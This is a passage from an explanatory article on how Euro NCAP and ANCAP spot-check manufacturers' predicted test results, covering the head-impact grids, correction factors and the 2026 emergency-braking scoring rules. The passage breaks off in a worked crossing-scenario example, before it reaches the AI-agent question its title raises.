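# Random verification of manufacturer-supplied results in vehicle safety ratings, and whether it could work for AI agents

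## Why safety ratings use manufacturers' own results

A New Car Assessment Programme (NCAP) tests new cars and publishes safety scores for buyers, usually as a number of stars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US government's road-safety agency, set up the first one in the late 1970s, and Europe, Japan and China later set up their own, according to *A Survey on Modelling of Automotive Radar Sensors*. Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997. Its ratings cover more than 90% of cars sold, according to *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness*.

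A good part of a Euro NCAP score comes from results supplied by the manufacturer, which states in advance how the car will perform at each point of a large grid of test conditions. Laboratories then test a few randomly chosen points, and the score changes if their results disagree with the manufacturer's. The reasons for this are mostly practical. Cars acquired safety features that nobody can judge from a single crash, and there were more conditions worth testing than anyone was willing to pay for.

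### Ratings and the law

A safety rating is separate from legal permission to sell a car. In the European Union, a public authority must approve each vehicle type before it goes on sale, and this type approval is based on tests set by regulation. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA tests some cars afterwards, and a failure usually leads to a recall. Both systems sort cars into pass or fail, and a rating programme grades the cars that pass. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), for example, does not allow testing to start until the manufacturer has handed over the type-approval certificate.

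The ratings test for things the law doesn't require. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues point out in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that legislation requires seatbelts and airbags to protect only a mid-sized man, while the rating also uses dummies the size of small women and large men. EU law has required speed assistance on new vehicle types since 2022, but the 2026 rating also checks on public roads whether the system gets the speed limit right. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomes this change in its news item *Euro NCAP* (2026).

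The same item calls the rating voluntary. The law doesn't require manufacturers to get one, but the choice isn't entirely theirs, because a Euro NCAP member or a third party can nominate any unrated model on sale in Europe without the maker's agreement.

### Who pays and who tests

Whoever nominates a model becomes its sponsor and pays for the tests, the assessment and the publication. The sponsor is often the manufacturer, which wants a star rating to advertise by the time the car goes on sale, but it can also be a Euro NCAP member, or the two can share the cost. Euro NCAP's secretariat collects the manufacturer's data, confirms which tests to run and settles disputes. Independent laboratories do the testing. Euro NCAP (2026) lists eleven in Europe, some accredited for only part of the programme.

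The sponsor normally picks the laboratory, so a manufacturer can pay for the test, choose who runs it and supply much of the data. Several rules limit the risk of bias this seems to create. Euro NCAP makes the final decision on the laboratory, and no make may use the same one more than three times in a row. The cars must come from series production, and Euro NCAP selects them at random. If inspectors find prototype parts on a test car, the manufacturer pays for a retest. Its next two models also face stricter selection, such as from dealer stock or during a plant visit, and no sooner than a month after the first customers take delivery.

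Manufacturers are also expected to supply the data Euro NCAP asks for. If a manufacturer sponsors the car and withholds data, testing cannot begin. If a Euro NCAP member sponsors the car and the manufacturer withholds data, the car usually scores zero for the relevant part of the assessment. In return, Euro NCAP promises to keep the data strictly confidential, so outsiders see the published result but not the files behind it.

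### From one crash to hundreds of conditions

Early programmes scored so few things that they could measure all of them themselves. The American programme began by crashing cars head-on into a rigid wall at 35 miles per hour. For its first two decades, Euro NCAP's frontal test crashed cars at 64 km/h into a deformable barrier that overlapped part of the car's front. Each such test destroys a car and yields one set of dummy readings at one speed. The 2026 programme still includes four tests of this kind: frontal crashes at 50 and 35 km/h, a side impact at 60 km/h, and a sideways slide into a pole at 32 km/h.

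Pedestrian protection is different. A pedestrian's head can hit almost anywhere on the bonnet or windscreen, and the severity of the impact depends on what lies underneath. Sheet metal gives way over empty space but not over a hinge or suspension tower, which may be only a hand's width away. Engineers can therefore infer little about neighbouring spots from a good result at one.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) raises a similar difficulty. Euro NCAP, which calls it "autonomous emergency braking", defines it as braking that the vehicle applies by itself when it detects a likely collision, to slow down or stop in time. Whether it works depends on the car's speed, what is in front of it, how that object is moving and which part of the car would hit it. A system that stops a car travelling at 40 km/h before it hits a stationary car may not respond when a motorcycle ahead brakes hard at 90 km/h.

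Ratings now cover many more possible tests than they once did. For head impacts, Euro NCAP's *Pedestrian Testing Protocol* (2011) let Euro NCAP itself choose at most 12 impact points. The grid that replaced this method commonly has more than 150, according to *The Pedestrian Protection in Vehicle Impacts* (Ponte, van den Berg and colleagues, 2013), which reports from the laboratory that tests for ANCAP, the Australasian programme. For collisions ahead of the car, Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) defines 21 scenarios, such as a car turning across an oncoming motorcycle or a child running out from behind an obstruction. Each scenario has its own table of speeds against impact positions or target speeds. Ten of these tables, all with a car or a motorcycle as the target, together contain up to 434 usable combinations. Pedestrian and cyclist scenarios add more,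 as do variations in the surroundings.

There are too many scenarios to drive on a test track for every new model. Fahrenkrog, Hammouda and colleagues write in *Virtual Simulation Based Assessment of ADAS in Consumer Tests by openPASS* that track tests alone will hardly be able to cover the growing number. Three of the four authors work at BMW, and the paper argues for simulation, which would suit a manufacturer, but their point about the number of scenarios is surely right.

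Hard figures for the cost of a test are scarce. The sponsorship rules name no prices. Cost has plainly shaped the programme, though. The 2011 protocol gives the wish "to reduce the test programme size" as its reason for stopping at 12 points, and Ellway and colleagues attribute the use of sled tests and simulation in the 2026 frontal assessment to the expense of crashing whole cars. (In a sled test, a laboratory accelerates seats, belts and dummies on a rail without wrecking a vehicle.)

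### The old method and its replacement

Under the November 2011 rules, laboratory staff divided the front of the car into a zone for children's heads and a zone for adults' heads, and each zone into six areas. They opened the bonnet and picked the spot in each area that seemed most likely to injure someone, such as a hinge, a wiper spindle or the battery. They then fired a headform, a sphere with sensors inside, at each spot. A manufacturer that thought a spot unrepresentative of its area could pay for a second test there, up to 12 extra tests in all. It could choose only which part of the area to test, and Euro NCAP again chose the worst point within that part.

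This approach sought out the dangerous places, but choosing them depended on someone's judgement. Ponte and colleagues cite a Subaru Impreza that scored 28 points out of 36 in Australia and 26 in Europe. The threshold between "acceptable" and "good" was 27.5, so the same car got two different ratings. One car is weak evidence, and the two-point difference might come from ordinary variation between tests as much as from the choice of spots. But a programme that wants manufacturers to accept its ratings has an obvious reason not to leave that choice to individual judgement.

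The replacement appeared in Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2012), dated February of that year. Ellway and colleagues give 2013 as the year Euro NCAP adopted it, so the rules came out in 2012 and the grid took effect in the following year's ratings. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before any test preparation begins, the manufacturer gives Euro NCAP a prediction for every point of the grid, either as a colour from green (best) to red (no credit) or as a number.
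2. Euro NCAP draws a sample of the points at random.
3. A laboratory tests those points on a real car and compares each result with the prediction, with some tolerance for the ordinary differences between one test and the next.
4. Euro NCAP adjusts the predicted score for the whole grid by a correction factor, which is the score measured at the tested points divided by the score predicted for them.

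Random verification is valuable mostly because the manufacturer must submit its results before anyone knows which test points will be drawn, so it cannot take care over only those points. The manufacturer reports first, much as it does under American self-certification, but the check comes before the rating is published, and a bad result lowers the score instead of leading to a recall.

The new system gives less weight to the worst spots. In the old one, the worst spot in an area could lower the head-impact score by up to a twelfth. On a grid of 150 points, a single very hard spot lowers the score by less than a hundredth, and the random draw will probably miss it. The car also now gets credit for all the places where it protects people. When Ponte and colleagues scored a 2012 Hyundai Santa Fe both ways, it got 10 points out of 24 under the old rules and 13 under the new. Not all of that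 difference comes from the choice of points, because the scoring bands also changed. The old rules gave nothing for a reading of 1,350 or more on the Head Injury Criterion, a measure of the risk of brain injury. The new ones give a quarter of a point up to 1,700, but they made full credit harder to get.

Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impact*, the July 2026 rules for these tests, a car whose manufacturer supplies no head-impact predictions still goes through the old November 2011 procedure, over a larger area than before. Manufacturers can therefore either supply predictions that will be spot-checked or let a laboratory look for the worst places on the car, and most would understandably rather predict.

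ANCAP uses the same procedure as Euro NCAP for pedestrian impacts, with prediction, random sampling and correction, and it also asks manufacturers for expected results in its braking tests. In the United States, NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) adopts most of Euro NCAP's pedestrian assessment methods, including its scoring of impact points.

### What rests on predictions in 2026

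Euro NCAP (2025) calls its 2026 rating overhaul the largest since it introduced the overall star rating in 2009. The rating now has four stages worth 100 points each. Safe Driving covers features such as driver monitoring and speed assistance, Crash Avoidance covers braking and steering systems, Crash Protection covers the crash tests and pedestrian impacts, and Post-Crash Safety covers rescue. A car's weakest stage determines its star rating. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) requires 80% in every stage for five stars, with lower thresholds for Safe Driving in 2026 and 2027 and for Crash Avoidance in 2026 only.

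Manufacturers' predictions matter most in the Crash Avoidance stage, where frontal collisions, the category that covers AEB, account for 60 of the 100 points. A car needs 70 points in this stage for five stars in 2026. The rest of the stage is worth 40, so at least 30 points must come from the grid that the manufacturer filled in, or 25 if the car can borrow the five surplus points that the rules allow from a neighbouring stage. A car with no points for frontal collisions could not get more than two stars.

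The head-impact grid is worth only 10 points in Crash Protection, but a low score on it can affect other points. Head and leg impacts together are worth 20 points, and a car that scores fewer than 10 of these cannot earn the 20 points for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. Another 20 points in Crash Protection come from sled tests and computer simulation, where the manufacturer again does much of the work.

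Manufacturers' own results also help decide which variants of a model a rating covers. Euro NCAP tests one variant, but buyers may be considering another with a different battery or a greater ride height. Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating* (2025) lets the rating apply to a second variant if the manufacturer's own data for that variant are within 10% of the tested car's scores and the overall rating would be no worse.

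Since 2026 manufacturers may also submit predictions for the full-scale crashes, but Euro NCAP still runs every one of those crashes. The predictions limit the effect of chance on the rating. If a dummy reading differs from the prediction by no more than a quarter of the width of a colour band, the predicted result counts, even when the measured one was worse. Otherwise the measured result counts. Ellway and colleagues explain that the aim was to avoid arguments over scatter in the tests and the dummies, and to make it easier to combine crash results with those from sleds and simulations. A manufacturer that would rather not predict can leave the form blank and be rated on the measured results.

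## The head-impact grid and the correction factor

Head impacts are the clearest case of scoring by prediction, because every grid point is a spot on the car and every result is a single number. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impacts Protocol* (2026) sets out the current rules for impacts with pedestrians and cyclists. ANCAP (2026) has its own edition, with the same scoring points available.

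### Marking the car

Laboratory staff mark the grid on the car. They hold one end of a flexible tape on the ground below the bumper and wrap it over the bumper, bonnet and windscreen along the car's centreline. They mark this line every 100 mm, starting at 1,000 mm and normally ending at 2,500 mm. From each mark they measure further points, also 100 mm apart, towards both sides of the car. They delete points within 50 mm of the side boundary of the test area, except on the A-pillars, the posts on either side of the windscreen. This leaves 259 points on the car in the protocol's worked example.

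Each point has a row number and a column number, both counted from the centreline point at 1,000 mm. Point 10,1, for example, is ten rows up, at 2,000 mm along the tape, and one column to the side.

Points up to 1,500 mm represent the heads of children and small adults, and points beyond 1,700 mm represent those of taller adults. Points beyond 2,100 mm represent the heads of cyclists, which tend to land further back. The choice of headform between 1,500 and 1,700 mm depends on where the bonnet ends. The laboratory fires the headform at 40 km/h and must hit within 10 mm of the point. The child headform normally strikes the bonnet and windscreen at 50 degrees to the ground, and the adult headform at 65 degrees. Staff have to replace dented parts between tests, so they keep the original marked bonnet as a reference and copy the points they need onto new ones.

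### From an impact to a colour

Sensors in the headform record how sharply it slows down, and a formula turns the recording into a single value of the Head Injury Criterion. The version Euro NCAP uses, HIC15, considers every stretch of the recording up to 15 milliseconds long and keeps the highest result:

HIC15 = maximum of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration from t₁ to t₂)^2.5

Times are in seconds and acceleration is in multiples of g, the acceleration due to gravity. A steady 100 g for 10 milliseconds gives exactly 1,000. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration over the same time makes the value more than five times as high, so a short, hard blow against a hinge scores much higher than a longer, softer one against sheet metal.

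Five colour bands turn the HIC15 value into points. The last column below shows which measurements Euro NCAP accepts as agreeing with a prediction.

| Colour | HIC15 | Points | Measurements accepted for this prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | below 650 | 1.00 | below 722.22 |
| Yellow | 650 to below 1,000 | 0.75 | 590.91 to below 1,111.11 |
| Orange | 1,000 to below 1,350 | 0.50 | 909.09 to below 1,500.00 |
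| Brown | 1,350 to below 1,700 | 0.25 | 1,227.27 to below 1,888.89 |
| Red | 1,700 or more | 0.00 | 1,545.45 or more |

### What the manufacturer sends, and when

Manufacturers must submit their predictions before the laboratory marks or tests anything, preferably along with the car. Euro NCAP (2013) also asked them for the grid coordinates, a justification for every point they considered unpredictable, and the number of extra tests they wanted to pay for.

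The protocol gives no reason for the deadline, but the deadline keeps the predictions independent of the draw. The coordinates identify the spot each prediction refers to. The laboratory compares three of its own marks with the manufacturer's coordinates. If they agree to within 10 mm, the laboratory accepts the predictions and tests at its own marks. If they don't, the laboratory and the manufacturer look for the cause, and Euro NCAP's secretariat decides how to proceed.

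A manufacturer that sends no predictions gets the old worst-spot procedure, though with current headforms and the colour limits above.

### Points outside the draw

Euro NCAP leaves some impact points out of the random draw. It counts every point on the A-pillars as red by default because the pillars are very stiff, and it does the same for the roof. If the manufacturer can show that the roof does better than red, the roof points join the ordinary grid. If it has fitted an A-pillar with cushioning, such as an external airbag, the laboratory can test the pillar separately. Each impact point on the pillar then scores 1 for an HIC15 below 1,000 at 20 km/h, 2 for an HIC15 below 1,700 at 30 km/h, or 3 for an HIC15 below 1,700 at 40 km/h. The maximum of 3 is three times what any other impact point on the car can score.

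Most green points in the middle of the windscreen also stay out of the draw. To be left out, a point must have green predictions all around it, lie more than 165 mm from the solid strip around the edge of the windscreen's mounting frame, and have nothing mounted behind it, such as a camera. Open glass presumably gives such reliable readings that more tests there would be a waste, but Euro NCAP still requires at least one verification test at one of these points. Euro NCAP used to be more generous. In the worked example it was still printing in December 2021, 15 "default green" points kept full credit whatever the tests found.

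The manufacturer can't tell what will happen at some points on the grid. A wiper arm may bend or hold, and a headlamp cover may crack at one impact and not at the next. The manufacturer may colour such points blue instead of predicting a result, but only on the plastic panel below the windscreen, the wiper arms and windscreen base, the headlamp glazing, and parts designed to break away, and it must support the choice with test results or simulations. Blue points form zones of one point or two adjacent points, with at most eight zones on the car. The laboratory tests one point in each zone, or relies on a matching zone on the other side of the car, and the whole zone takes the measured colour.

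Marking a bad spot blue is therefore a poor way to hide it, because a blue zone is certain to get a measured result, while an ordinary point has only a small chance of being tested. In return, a surprise in a blue zone affects only that zone and its mirror image, because blue results don't enter the correction factor.

### The draw

The sponsor pays for ten verification tests. The manufacturer may pay for up to ten more, but it must state how many when it submits its predictions. Without that rule, a manufacturer could wait for the first ten results and buy more tests only if they went badly. The secretariat picks all the test locations at random and at the same time, no matter who pays, and every result counts towards the correction factor. The protocol doesn't describe how the secretariat makes the draw, so manufacturers have to trust that it is random.

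The draw matches the proportions of the predicted colours. If two-fifths of the eligible points are yellow, about four of the ten tests should go to yellow points. This prevents an unrepresentative sample, such as one made up almost entirely of red points. Some tests can still go to red points, where they can't catch exaggeration because a red prediction scores zero and the measured result can't be worse.

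Apart from that, any eligible point can be selected, even one right beside another selected point, as long as damage from one impact doesn't affect the next. In the worked example, 237 points have ordinary predictions, so ten tests cover about 4% of them.

### The tolerance

Two laboratories that hit the same spot will rarely get the same HIC15. The rules let the headform's speed vary by 0.2 metres per second around a target of 11.1. If the surface behaves like a simple spring, that alone can move HIC15 by about 4.5% either way. The manufacturer's figure may also come from a simulation. Euro NCAP therefore applies a 10% tolerance to the measured value in both directions. A measurement agrees with a green prediction if it is below 722.22, because a 10% reduction then brings it below 650. The lowest measurement that agrees with a yellow prediction is 590.91, which a 10% increase brings to 650.

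The predicted colour stands if the measurement falls within the accepted range, even if the measurement was better. If the measurement falls outside the range, it alone determines the colour. A location predicted green keeps its full point if it measures 720 but drops to 0.75 if it measures 725.

The accepted ranges of neighbouring colours overlap. A spot that measures 700 counts as green if the manufacturer predicted green and as yellow if it predicted yellow, so the manufacturer gains slightly by predicting the better colour at borderline points.

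### The correction factor and its limits

Once each tested point has a colour, the correction factor follows:

correction factor = measured score of the verification points ÷ their predicted score

The correction factor doesn't apply to the default red and blue points. It can be above 1, so a manufacturer that was too cautious gets some credit back, but the final score can't exceed 100%.

Euro NCAP accepts the data only if the factor is between 0.85 and 1.15. If it falls outside those limits, the secretariat investigates the cause and decides what to do. The protocol sets no fixed penalty and doesn't list the options, so a manufacturer can't know beforehand how the secretariat would respond to a very inaccurate prediction.

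The limits used to be much wider. When Euro NCAP introduced the method in February 2012, it accepted any factor from 0.5 to 1.5. Its March 2017 rules accepted 0.75 to 1.25, and the present limits were in place by December 2021. The November 2017 version of Australia's ANCAP *Assessment Protocol Pedestrian Protection* (2017) still has the 0.75 to 1.25 range. ANCAP's *Assessment Protocol Vulnerable Road User Protection* (2023) has the present one, and its version history lists a February 2019 amendment on the "application of correction factor". ANCAP probably narrowed the range then, and Euro NCAP may well have done so at about the same time.

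The tighter limits make a large practical difference. If the manufacturer predicted 6.25 points for ten tested spots, as in the example below, the factor falls by 0.04 each time a spot turns out one colour worse than predicted. The 2012 limits would have allowed twelve such drops and the 2017 limits six. The current limits allow three, and a fourth leads to an investigation.

### The worked example

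The manufacturer in the protocol's example predicts 63 green points, 98 yellow, 34 orange, 3 brown and 39 red, worth 154.25 points in total. (The protocol's summary prints 248 as the number of predicted points. The colours add up to 237, and the difference equals the 11 default red points, which don't affect the score.) The grid also has 8 A-pillar points with some protection and 3 blue points, which makes 259. The secretariat draws ten points for testing:

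| Point | Prediction | Predicted points | Measured HIC15 | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,−6 | Red | 0.00 | 2,782.73 | 0.00 |
| 9,2 | Green | 1.00 | 541.06 | 1.00 |
| 2,5 | Orange | 0.50 | 768.13 | 0.75 |
| 1,−1 | Yellow | 0.75 | 813.81 | 0.75 |
| 8,−4 | Green | 1.00 | 558.93 | 1.00 |
| 14,−1 | Yellow | 0.75 | 372.36 | 1.00 |
| 13,7 | Red | 0.00 | 9,999.00 | 0.00 |
| 4,−5 | Yellow | 0.75 | 750.97 | 0.75 |
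| 15,5 | Yellow | 0.75 | 347.62 | 1.00 |
| 10,1 | Yellow | 0.75 | 600.48 | 0.75 |
| Total | | 6.25 | | 7.00 |

Point 10,1 measures 600.48, which is green by the ordinary bands. But the manufacturer predicted yellow, and a yellow prediction holds from 590.91 upwards, so the point stays yellow and scores 0.75. Point 2,5 measures 768.13 against a prediction of orange. An orange prediction holds only from 909.09 upwards, so the tolerance doesn't apply. The measurement is in the yellow band, so its score rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

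The correction factor is 7.00 ÷ 6.25 = 1.12. Without the tolerance, point 10,1 would have counted as green and the factor would have been 7.25 ÷ 6.25 = 1.16, just outside the accepted limits, which would have led to an investigation instead of a routine correction.

The rest is addition:

1. The predicted 154.25 points, multiplied by 1.12, become 172.76.
2. The A-pillars add 14 points. One test at 20 km/h earns 1 point for each of two grid points, and one test at 30 km/h earns 2 points for each of six.
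3. The blue points add 1.5. The laboratory tests one of them and measures 1,200, which is orange, and all three get 0.5.
4. The total is 188.26 out of 259, or 72.687%, which gives 7.269 of the 10 points for head impacts.

Without the correction, the car would have scored 6.55. The extra 0.7 comes from three tested spots that each scored one colour better than predicted. Two of these, in rows 14 and 15, are high on the windscreen, yet the factor raises the score for the whole grid. Even the 63 green points, which already had full marks, now count as 70.56.

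A tested point therefore affects the score far more than an untested one. One colour step at an untested point moves the score by about 0.01 out of 10, while the same step at a tested point moves it by about 0.24. If the manufacturer pays for ten more tests, the effect of each step at a tested point is roughly halved, which is probably the best reason to buy them.

ANCAP's 2023 protocol includes an example in which the correction lowers the score. Ten tested grid points have a predicted total of 7.00 but earn 6.50, because two of them turn out one colour worse than predicted. One predicted green measures 800.50, and one predicted orange measures 1,558.20. Dividing 6.50 by 7.00 gives a correction factor of 0.929, which cuts the grid's predicted score from 144 to 133.776 points.

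Both examples are illustrations, so their correction factors aren't evidence of how accurate real predictions are. For real cars, Euro NCAP's rules on presenting head-impact results call for an outline of the car's front with a coloured area for each grid location, but don't mention the correction factor. Because the laboratory measures so few of the points, most of the colours must show the manufacturer's predictions.

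### Leg impacts and pop-up bonnets

Leg-impact scores rely much less on trust in the manufacturer. The manufacturer makes no colour predictions for the bumper, which has a single row of points across the car. The secretariat picks the centre point or the one next to it as the start, and the laboratory tests every second point outwards from there. An untested point gets the worse of its neighbours' results, and both sides of the car normally share the same scores. In one of the protocol's examples, which uses the same method for the pelvis, a single bad reading gives six of nine points a score of zero. A manufacturer that considers this unfair can pay for tests at points that would otherwise go untested, but it must name those points before the secretariat picks the start. Testing every second point takes only three tests on a row of nine or eleven points, but it would take far too many on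 a grid of 259.

Pop-up bonnets, which rise to leave more room above the engine when sensors detect an impact with a pedestrian, need extra checks. The manufacturer must show that the sensors respond even to the pedestrian who is hardest to detect, and whether the bonnet is fully up before the head arrives. If it is, and it stays up, the laboratory can test with the bonnet already raised. Otherwise, the laboratory has to coordinate the headform's timing with the bonnet's movement at the affected points. Euro NCAP carries out or witnesses at least the detection test farthest from the sensors, which is a likely weak spot rather than a random choice.

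A deployable bonnet stays down at low speeds, and Euro NCAP requires it to protect people then too. The manufacturer supplies results for every point in the affected area at the lowest speed that triggers the system. At least two-thirds of the points must have an HIC15 of no more than 1,000, and no point that the manufacturer predicted as green, yellow or orange at 40 km/h may exceed 1,350. The secretariat may choose up to three points at random for physical tests just below the triggering speed. Euro NCAP applies no correction factor here. If the car misses any of these requirements, the laboratory runs all the pedestrian tests with the bonnet down.

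## The emergency-braking grid under the 2026 rules

For emergency braking, each grid cell is a driving situation instead of a spot on a car. There are many more cells, and since January 2026 Euro NCAP has treated wrong predictions differently. It draws cells separately for each scenario and counts how many perform at least as well as predicted. The manufacturer then keeps all, part or none of the score it claimed for that scenario. Euro NCAP first published these rules in March 2025. This section describes the July 2026 version unless another date is given.

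### One grid per scenario

Each row of a grid is a speed of the test car. In most scenarios each column is an impact position, the place on the car's front where the target would end up if nobody braked. The edge nearest the kerb is 0% and the opposite edge is 100%. With a stationary car ahead, the grid runs from 10 to 80 km/h and from −25% to 125%, and has 56 cells. At the two outermost positions, the middle of the other car's tail lies beyond the edge of the test car, so the cars would only clip each other.

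When another vehicle crosses the car's path, or the car turns across an oncoming vehicle's path, the columns are the target's speeds instead. Some pedestrian scenarios have separate grids for daylight and darkness, and the turning scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists have one for each direction of the target. The 21 scenarios therefore produce 27 grids, each with its own draw.

Every grid has a standard range, which Euro NCAP defines as the "most basic and controlled format" of the scenario, and an extended range with other impact positions or speeds. In crossing scenarios between vehicles, three parked cars block the view in the standard range, while the view is clear in the extended range. The standard range is therefore harder in that respect.

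The 60 points for frontal collisions go mostly to the standard range:

| Target | Standard | Extended | Robustness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car or motorcycle in the same or opposite direction | 12 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Car or motorcycle, test car turning | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Car or motorcycle, crossing | 12 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | 16 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 48 | 6 | 6 | 60 |

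The robustness points reward cars that still perform when something about the test changes slightly.

A car must meet some conditions before it can score. The braking system must be on at the start of every journey, and a single quick push of a button must not switch it off. The car must avoid a stationary car at every standard impact position at speeds up to 20 km/h. It must also respond to a pedestrian from 10 km/h, by day and by night.

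### From colours to points

The meaning of each colour depends on the scenario. When the car approaches another vehicle from behind, or meets a pedestrian or cyclist who is crossing or moving the same way, the colour depends on the relative speed at impact. In head-on scenarios, it depends on how much the car slows before the crash. Both measures use all five colours. The other turning and crossing scenarios use only two, green if the car avoids the collision and red if it doesn't.

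Some cells test a warning instead of automatic braking. At 60 to 80 km/h towards a stationary car or motorcycle, the manufacturer chooses which one the laboratory tests. If it chooses the warning, a robot brakes in place of the driver, starting 1.2 seconds after the warning sounds, at about 4 metres per second squared. For a pedestrian or cyclist travelling the same way as the car, a warning is green if it comes at least 1.7 seconds before the collision would happen.

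In the standard range, the colours earn the same points as on the head-impact grid, from 1 for green down to nothing for red in steps of a quarter. Euro NCAP then scales the total to the points available for the scenario:

standard score = sum of cell points × maximum standard score ÷ number of standard cells

Suppose a scenario has 20 standard cells and a maximum of 2.4 points, and the manufacturer predicts 12 green cells, 4 yellow, 2 orange and 2 red. The cells add up to 12 + 3 + 1 = 16, so the claimed score is 16 × 2.4 ÷ 20 = 1.92.

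Scoring in the extended range is more lenient for individual cells but stricter for the total. Any colour except red earns the full point for the cell. A manufacturer whose total is below 50% of the available score then gets no points, one that reaches 50% gets half, and one that reaches 75% gets three-quarters. Only a range with no red cells gets full points. With ten extended cells, for example, seven non-red cells earn half the points and eight earn three-quarters.

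A car that often braked hard without cause would do very well on this grid, since every cell contains something to brake for. When a car slows by more than 35 km/h at test speeds of 40 km/h or more, Euro NCAP therefore asks the manufacturer for a dossier, which must show that the system rarely brakes without cause in real traffic. Euro NCAP can choose to check this with scenarios in which the car should not react.

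The predictions may also apply only to certain drivers. A manufacturer can link the braking system to the camera that monitors the driver, so that the car reacts earlier when the driver is distracted. In the extended range of the stationary-car scenario, such a car may do nothing for an attentive driver. The laboratory then runs its checks with a distracted driver or with the camera covered, whichever lets the car perform at least as well as predicted. This seems reasonable, because an attentive driver needs less help and would find early braking irritating, but it means that a green cell doesn't always show that the car would brake for an attentive driver.

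### Self-claims and virtual testing

The manufacturer has two main ways of predicting the cells.

With a self-claim, the manufacturer fills in the colours, and Euro NCAP requires no further evidence except in the dangerous cases covered below. The form looks the same whether the colours come from months of track tests or from an engineer's judgement.

In virtual testing, the manufacturer produces its predictions by computer simulation. A separate Euro NCAP protocol governs the simulation and sets its acceptance criteria. If the simulation fails those criteria, Euro NCAP treats all the scenarios in that cluster as self-claims, so the manufacturer keeps its predictions but loses the more lenient scoring for simulated results.

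Since July 2026, a manufacturer that simulates any part of a range must simulate every result it claims in that range. The October 2025 version of the rules (Euro NCAP, 2025) did not require this, so a manufacturer could have simulated only the cells where its model worked well and claimed results for the rest without simulating them.

A manufacturer can also send no predictions. The laboratory then follows an approach that the secretariat defines, and the rules don't describe it.

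### The draw

As with head impacts, Euro NCAP draws the cells at random in proportion to the predicted colours. But here it leaves out every cell the manufacturer predicted as red, so it checks only cells that earn points.

The number of checks is small in every scenario:

- Five standard cells where a car or motorcycle crosses the test car's path.
- Four in each of the two head-on scenarios.
- Three in every other grid.
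- Two extended cells in every grid.

If a manufacturer claims performance everywhere, there are 87 standard and 54 extended checks in total. Twelve of these are for the head-on scenarios, where the manufacturer supplies evidence and the laboratory normally does no driving, so up to 129 checks take place on the track. That is far more than the ten headform tests, but each grid gets only a few checks. The grid for a slower car ahead gets five for its 77 cells, and the crossing grid gets seven for its 33.

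In crossing scenarios, the laboratory also chooses at random whether the other vehicle comes from the left or the right. The manufacturer makes one prediction for both directions.

### The tolerance

For braking, the tolerance is 2 km/h on the impact speed. Euro NCAP's example is a car that approaches a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h:

| Predicted colour | Impact speed in km/h | Impact speed accepted for this prediction |
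|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | below 2 |
| Yellow | above 0, up to 10 | above 0, up to 12 |
| Orange | above 10, up to 20 | above 8, up to 22 |
| Brown | above 20, up to 30 | above 18, up to 32 |
| Red | above 30 | not in the draw |

If the manufacturer predicted yellow and the car hits the motorcycle at 11 km/h, the cell passes, although 11 km/h is in the orange band. At 13 km/h, the cell fails.

The tolerance officially applies in both directions, as it does for head impacts, but this no longer matters under the current scoring. A cell passes if the car does as well as predicted or better, and a better result earns nothing extra. The two-way wording was in the 2023 rules, under which better results could raise the score, and seems to have been carried over.

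Two kilometres per hour is little leeway for a car that only just stops. A car might start braking at a fixed time before the collision, brake equally hard on every run and stop right at the target from exactly 60 km/h. The laboratory may drive up to 1 km/h faster than the nominal speed, and at 61 km/h the same car would still be moving at about 8 km/h when it reached the target, because the last few metres of braking remove a lot of speed. It would fail a green prediction by a wide margin. A real system doesn't behave quite so simply, but a manufacturer that predicts green for a cell like this is taking a risk.

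### The two extra runs

If a car falls short of the predicted result at a cell, the manufacturer may pay for two more runs. The cell passes only if the car achieves the predicted result in both.

This helps a car that had bad luck more than one that usually fails. If a car achieves the predicted result in a share p of all runs at a cell, and the runs are independent, its chance of passing is

p + (1 − p) × p²

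A car that succeeds in 80% of runs passes about 93% of the time. One that succeeds in 50% of runs passes 62.5% of the time, and one that succeeds in 20% passes 23% of the time, only slightly more often than it would without the extra runs.

The extra runs apply only to plain tests. The laboratory first tests the standard cells with one small, randomly chosen change, if the manufacturer claimed the car can cope with it. If the car falls short, the laboratory repeats the test without the change, and only a failure in that repeat counts against the cell.

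### How much of the claim survives

Once the laboratory has finished a scenario, the number of failed cells determines how much of the claimed score the manufacturer keeps. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for virtual testing and the second for self-claims:

| Cells tested | No failures | One failure | Two failures | Three failures | Four failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 60% / 0% | 40% / 0% | 20% / 0% |
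| 4 | 100% | 75% | 50% / 0% | 25% / 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 67% | 33% / 0% | 0% | |
| 2 | 100% | 50% / 0% | 0% | | |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | | | |

With virtual testing, the manufacturer keeps the share of cells that passed. A self-claiming manufacturer also keeps that share after one failure if the laboratory tests at least three cells, but a second failure voids the claim. In the extended range, where the laboratory tests only two cells, one failure voids the claim.

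The rows for one and two cells also apply to the standard range. Euro NCAP added them there in July 2026, presumably for manufacturers that claim so little in a scenario that there are fewer than three cells to draw.

The size of an error makes no difference, so a cell predicted green fails completely whether it turns out yellow or red. On the head-impact grid, the same prediction would lose a quarter of a point for yellow and a whole point for red.

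### A crossing scenario, worked through

In the scenario where another car crosses at a junction, the standard range is worth 6 points and the extended range 0.75. Suppose the manufacturer predicts green for three-quarters of the standard cells and red for the rest, and green for every extended cell. It then claims 4.5 points for the standard range and the full 0.75 for the extended range.

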